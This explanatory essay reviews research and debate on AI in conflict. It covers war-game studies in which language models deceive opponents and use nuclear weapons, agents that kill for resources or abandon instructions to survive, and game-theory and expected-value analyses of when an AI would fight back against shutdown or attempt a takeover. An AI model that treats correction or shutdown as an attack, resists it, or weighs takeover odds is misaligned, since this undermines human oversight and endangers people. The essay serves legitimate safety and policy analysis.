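Researchers have begun testing how current AI systems behave in conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models could announce one intention and act on another, and sometimes did so to deceive their opponent. They also reasoned about what the opponent believed and assessed their own strategic ability before acting.

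According to New Scientist, the study covered 21 games and 329 turns, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when in serious trouble, although some reduced their level of violence.

In Payne's study, the AI models counter-escalated in response to threats more often than they complied, whereas threatened states in Sechser's data complied fully with 41 percent of threats. When both sides had high credibility, conflict accelerated rather than becoming less likely, which fits Clifton's warning about believable threats. The models also readily crossed the nuclear threshold, one of the best-known focal points in human warfare. They certainly knew about the taboo, so knowing a human convention was not enough to make them follow it.

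Earlier models escalated too. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which the same language model controlled eight countries for two simulated weeks. All five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

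Language models can look more cooperative in simpler games. Brookins and DeBacker (2024) found that GPT-3.5 showed human-like tendencies toward fairness and cooperation in standard economic games. But the same models can behave very differently when the payoffs change, as Masumori and Ikegami found in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). They put language-model agents in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic computer model of a society that lives on scattered resources. The agents used energy and died if they ran out. They could gather more, share it, reproduce or attack one another.

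In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, AI agents shared resources and reproduced without being told to when resources were plentiful. Under extreme scarcity, some agents killed others for their energy, and attack rates in the strongest models exceeded 80 percent. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone. Many turned back to avoid dying, and the share that followed the instruction fell from 100 to 33 percent. These results support the idea that scarcity can turn exchange into predation, although words such as "energy" and "death" may also have prompted the models to imitate stories about survival.

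### Why games may be a poor guide

A language model playing a war game loses nothing if a city in the game is destroyed. It may recognize that it is in a game and continue the story in the way that seems most fitting, and stories and war games about nuclear crises often escalate. A real system with resources to lose might be more careful, but it might also be more dangerous if training had given it lasting goals that a short game's prompt doesn't provide.

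Small changes to a game can greatly affect models' choices. Lamparth and colleagues found significant effects from changes to the scenario. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English, and tests whether other languages' cultural associations make models more restrained. If the language of a prompt can change a decision about nuclear weapons, one simulation is weak evidence of a model's fixed preferences.

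The samples are also small. If a model in Payne's study had a 13 percent chance of giving in during any one game, there would be about a one in 20 chance that it never gave in across 21 games. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, and they may behave differently. A crisis simulation starts after ordinary bargaining has broken down, so it can't show how often two AI systems would have settled earlier. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of decisions, including arms control.

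The crisis games also gave the models human roles, as leaders of countries with cities and armies. The models could not restore themselves from backups, inspect a copy of their opponent or build a successor to enforce a treaty. The games therefore test how language models play human leaders, and they leave out most of the ways a conflict involving AI systems would differ from a human one.

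## Would a much stronger AI gain more by trading with people than by taking?

In the comments on Dung's paper, Matthew Barnett argued that neither a future AI's far greater power nor its indifference to people would make war likely, though people who worry about AI often point to both. Economists' models of war already assume that the parties don't care about each other, and war still leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. Barnett wrote that the point "has little to do with the values of the parties going to war".

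The bargaining model gives this some support, but a deal that both sides prefer to war could still leave people with almost nothing.

Barnett gives another reason people might do better than that. An AI system that wanted only paperclips could take a job, do it well and spend its wages on paperclips, which would be safer than trying to seize the world. People would live on the wealth they already own and on government benefits. AI systems might find it easy to rob them, but most societies don't rob the elderly, even though that is easy too. AI systems would also have a selfish reason to respect property. Each will become obsolete when a better model arrives, and if robbing the obsolete were customary, it could lose its own savings.

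This last reason works only if AI systems expect their successors to treat people and old AI systems alike. A newer system could respect older systems' property and still take people's. European states did something similar between 1815 and 1914, when they largely left one another's established colonies alone while conquering much of Africa and Asia.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai replied that people may have "wildly irrational beliefs" about their chances in a war with AI, because they have no past cases to learn from, but thought a more likely cause of war was that neither side could guarantee the peace. People couldn't know whether the AI side would take everything once it became stronger, and any proof it offered might be a trick.

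Without such guarantees, Wei Dai expected peace to end with people losing their property, either all at once or gradually through scams, blackmail and theft. People would have become "almost pure consumers", who produce little compared with what they use. Societies have often robbed or killed such groups, including landlords after communist takeovers.

Barnett accepted that a war between people and AI was plausible, perhaps more than 10 percent likely, but did not think it was the default outcome. Barnett has since put the chance that misaligned AGI directly causes human extinction at about 5 percent, if transformative AI arrives this century. Barnett sees no good reason to expect private information, commitment problems or indivisible prizes to cause a war with AGI. Goldstein, whose paper partly responds to an exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai, considers the first two especially likely.

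Barnett and Wei Dai disagree at least as much about what peace would be like. Retired people also consume more than they produce, and most of them keep their savings. But they can vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire too. Landlords facing a revolution had much less protection. Whether people would end up more like the retirees or the landlords depends partly on whether AI systems still had something to gain or fear from them.

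### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under current law, people and AGI would probably attack each other even though both would do better in peace. Their article in the *Virginia Law Review* starts from this game:

| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

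If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

Salib and Goldstein count shutting an AI system down, retraining it or controlling it completely as attacks by people. The law treats AI systems as their developers' property, so a company can legally do any of these things, and it often has reason to. For example, a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The company benefits from replacing the first system, but everyone shares the risk that the system will fight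 back.

The two sides face a severe commitment problem. Neither can bind itself to hold back, so they can't simply agree to divide the 6,000 that peace is worth.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the prediction depends on the order of the payoffs, and they mention two other games that could apply. Changing a few of their numbers shows how much the order matters.

In an assurance game, peace is the best outcome for both sides. Suppose an attack would destroy so much that the payoff from attacking a passive opponent was only 2,500. Each side would then prefer to hold back if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so only mistrust could lead to war.

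In a game of chicken, war is worse for each side than submitting. If mutual attack gave each side a payoff of -1,000 instead of 1,000, a side that was certain of being attacked would do better to submit and get 0. The likely result is a coerced settlement that favors whichever side is first to commit to attacking.

Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three games to escape. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so the game is more useful for showing which legal changes could help than for showing that war is the default.

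### How repeated trade could change the game

Threatening to punish AI systems that attack would help little in this game, since they already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help more. Suppose people can still make an AI system work for them, but have to treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI would get more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people would get more than if they left it alone.

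But this solution is fragile. If attacking a passive opponent yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, people and an obedient AI would have only 3,999 to share. No division would satisfy both, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. People would also be tempted to withdraw a right that cost them money, so AI systems might not rely on it.

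Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as corporations can. An AI system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. Courts can enforce small trades, but a contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the victim of a breach might have no court left to sue in.

In one example, each completed trade gives both sides 3. A buyer who took the goods and refused to pay would get 5 without courts, but only 2 with them. A successful attack yields 5,000, far more than a single trade. But the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001. An attack would end the trading, so both would do better to keep the peace.

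This result depends on how patient the AI system is. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But with enough discounting, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is better. Trade can be worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. With one trade a day, an AI system could discount the future by up to about 20 percent a year and still gain more by trading, but with one trade a year it would have to be almost perfectly patient.

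The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, even if the attacker has already traded for years. A real attacker might keep its earlier earnings and add the prize to them. It would then compare the prize only with future trade, and its earnings might have made victory easier.

An AI system that expects an attack does better to attack first, even if future trade is worth much more than the prize. When future trade is worth 10,000 to each side, an AI system should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that people will hold back too. When trade is worth 5,500, that chance has to be more than two in three.

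Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting these rights early, while AI systems are still weak enough for people to exploit. Giving up that advantage would be a credible signal that people intended to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to privacy, to copy themselves freely or to improve themselves, because these rights could hide a shift in power or speed it up.

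### Why the proposal stops at moderate power

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to moderately powerful AI systems, meaning those with abilities within a wide margin of human level. Weaker systems are no great danger, because people can reliably control them. If a system could reliably overpower humanity with little loss to itself, they write, people would die whether or not it had rights.

They think an AI system could become much more capable than people before it would gain more by taking than by trading. For taking to be better, it would have to defeat people quickly and using few resources, before they could destroy the things it wanted, and have no use for their work.

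The proposal could also help a moderately powerful system become a dangerous one, since money buys computing power, weapons and influence. Salib and Goldstein would respond by attaching duties to the rights. For example, AI systems might have to report how they used their computing power and get permission before improving themselves. Because the systems would own property, the threat of losing it would give them some reason to comply.

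They argue that granting rights would still reduce the risk overall, because war is nearly certain without them. Suppose people have an even chance of winning a war against a moderately powerful system and no chance against a very powerful one. If war is certain without rights, people lose half the time, so granting rights is safer if the chance of a later war against a very powerful system is below 50 percent. But if war is only 20 percent likely without rights, people lose only 10 percent of the time, so the chance of a later war must be below 10 percent. The safety argument for granting rights is therefore stronger for someone who expects war without them than for someone who agrees with Barnett that war is unlikely.

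### How much could people keep?

Even if a very powerful AI system preferred a deal to a war, people might not get much from the deal. Suppose the AI would win a war 99 percent of the time, and would lose 0.1 percent of the value of everything in dispute by fighting, whether or not it won. People could keep at most 1.1 percent, which is their 1 percent chance of winning plus the 0.1 percent the AI would avoid losing.

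| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Most people could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.11% |

These are upper limits, and people might get much less, as the weaker side does in Fearon's simplest model.

A 2026 reply to Barnett is about whether such a small share could keep everyone alive. At Bangladesh's population density, about 1,300 people per square kilometer, everyone in the world would fit on about 6 percent of the habitable land, but farming now uses about 44 percent. If people kept 1.1 percent of the habitable land and farmed it as they do today, they could feed only about one person in 40, or one in ten if each person needed only a quarter as much farmland.

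But 1.1 percent of the value in dispute could include much more than 1.1 percent of the land. An AI system might care much more about computer chips than about farmland, and then it could leave people a lot of farmland while giving up little that it values. What's in dispute might also extend far beyond the Earth. *Agenda* describes a hypothetical AI system that offers people 0.1 percent of the reachable universe if they don't resist. That would be vastly more than people have now, and much better than a war they would almost certainly lose. *Agenda* still treats such an offer as a sign that alignment has failed catastrophically.

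The reply to Barnett argues that the Earth's resources would be especially valuable to an AI system early in its expansion. The universe is expanding, so any delay would put part of it permanently out of reach, and leaving land and energy for people could cause a delay. This objection is stronger if the AI is racing a rival than if it expects to expand unopposed for billions of years, in which case it might lose very little from a short delay. In either case, people need food now. A promise of distant galaxies would not help them if the AI needed their farmland first, and they would have no way to enforce the promise later.

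People could raise the limit on the share they keep by making war more damaging to the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. If this raised the AI's losses from war by 5 percent of the prize, people could keep up to 6.1 percent instead of 1.1. But the AI would have to believe the system would work, and people would have to make sure it never went off by accident. According to the reply, people probably couldn't threaten enough damage to secure everything they need. Even sabotage with every nuclear weapon on Earth might not be enough against AI systems that had spread widely.

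### What comparative advantage guarantees

People might also keep more if an AI system needed their work. According to *AGI & War*, people currently contribute more to production than land or machines do, so killing them would destroy most of the economy's value. In response to Garett Jones, the essay argues that AGI would change this. If machines could do people's work, today's trade between strong and weak parties would be poor evidence of how AGI would behave.

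Economists often argue that even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Although Alice is faster, she saves $200 by hiring Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage in preparing tax returns because the work she gives up to do them is worth less than the work Alice would give up.

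An AI system might hire people for the same reason. AI systems can copy themselves, so they may never be short of time, but every copy needs chips. If chips are scarce, an AI system might pay people to maintain its servers so it could use its computing power for something more valuable. The economist Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid jobs this way even if AI systems were better at everything.

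But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. In an invented example, an AI would need $1 of computing power to repair a server, and a person would need ten hours. The AI would pay at most $1 for the repair, or ten cents an hour. Both sides gain from any lower price if the worker has nothing better to do, but if food costs $3 a day, the worker will still starve. If computing power became 100 times as valuable and nothing else changed, the AI would pay up to $100 for the repair, and the worker could live well. If the AI then found a way to make the repair with a thousandth of the computing power, it would pay at most ten cents.

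AI systems could also make food more expensive, even if wages stayed the same, by bidding for the land and energy that people need. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails if energy is the resource an AI system lacks most. Keeping a human worker alive would then use energy that the AI could use more efficiently itself, so the AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a capable AI system would overcome such a shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors.

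The theory also compares trade with no trade, not with theft. Suppose the worker repairs one server a day for 60 cents, so the AI gains 40 cents a day. The worker's land would be worth $3 a day to the AI as a site for solar panels. The AI would gain more by taking the land, even if it lost the worker's repairs, unless taking it cost more than $2.60 a day. The United States took land from Native nations even though some of them were useful trading partners.

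### "We don't trade with ants"

Skeptics of trade with AI often compare people to ants. People are so much more powerful than ants that they take what they want and otherwise ignore them, and a sufficiently powerful AI might treat people the same way.

The AI researcher Katja Grace disagrees with this explanation of why we don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as clearing blocked pipes, chasing away other insects or looking for leaks inside walls. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of food a day and could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5. We can't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. AI systems can already talk to people, so they wouldn't have this problem.

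Critics answered that communication isn't enough for trade. Ants would also have to keep promises, work reliably and use fewer resources than any alternative. People may meet the first two conditions, but an advanced AI system could probably build a machine that did the same work with fewer resources. It might also be able to change people to suit its purposes, as people have done with animals.

The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that people communicate with many animals well enough to use them but rarely trade with them. A dog that earns millions in films gets biscuits and affection. People bred wolves into more manageable dogs. They replaced the less cooperative Syrian wild ass with horses and later drove the wild ass to extinction. Beekeepers keep bees alive for honey and pollination, but they replace the honey they take with cheap syrup and kill colonies that cause trouble.

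These cases suggest that a useful partner may not get a fair share of the gains. But unlike dogs or bees, people can understand contracts, organize resistance and threaten an AI system's property. How much these abilities would help people depends on how much damage they could still threaten to do.

Suppose a homeowner would have to spend $20 on poison to get rid of an ant colony. If the ants could talk, they could offer to leave for $1, and both sides would gain. But if the ants believed the homeowner's threat, they might leave for nothing. The cost of the poison limits what the ants could ask for but doesn't guarantee them any payment. The agreement would also be a coerced settlement if the ants had lived there before the house was built.

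### How easy would taking be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that many warnings about AI takeover assume that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If so, almost any unmet desire might be reason enough to try. Otherwise, the AI has to weigh its chance of success, how much better a takeover would be than the best peaceful alternative, how bad failure would be, and how much it objects to the methods it would have to use.

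In an invented example, an AI system values control of the world at 100, a peaceful life under human laws at 60 and a failed takeover at 0. Its dislike of lying and violence lowers the value of any attempt by 10, so it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 70 percent.

| What the AI system is like | Chance of success at which a takeover becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| As described | 70% |
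| A peaceful life is worth 80 | 90% |
| Its dislike of the methods is worth 40 | 100% |

Property rights and wages could make a peaceful life more valuable to the AI, as in the second row. This would deter a system with an 80 percent chance of success, but not one with a 99 percent chance. In the third row, a takeover would be worthwhile for the AI only if success were certain. But if it had many ways to take over, it might find one that its scruples didn't rule out. For example, an AI system trained never to kill might still be willing to take control of the world's money and computers.

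A takeover is also useful to an AI system only if its goals extend far enough into the future. If it cares only about fetching coffee in the next five minutes, it has no use for a takeover that would take a month. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments are weak here because they often assume that an AI system will care about the entire future. But companies want AI systems that can pursue profits or research over months or years, which may be long enough.

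Carlsmith thinks the incentives of earlier, weaker systems deserve attention even if later ones could take over easily. If people can give the weaker systems good reasons to cooperate, those systems might help with alignment research and computer security before more powerful ones arrive.

A peaceful life might also be worth nearly 100 to an AI system if it expected to acquire almost everything legally, so it would have little reason to attack. In this kind of takeover, AI systems would fairly outcompete people and accumulate almost all the wealth. Barnett considers this much better than a violent takeover and "not very bad" by itself. People could still live well on a small share of a much larger economy, but only as long as AI systems kept respecting their property.
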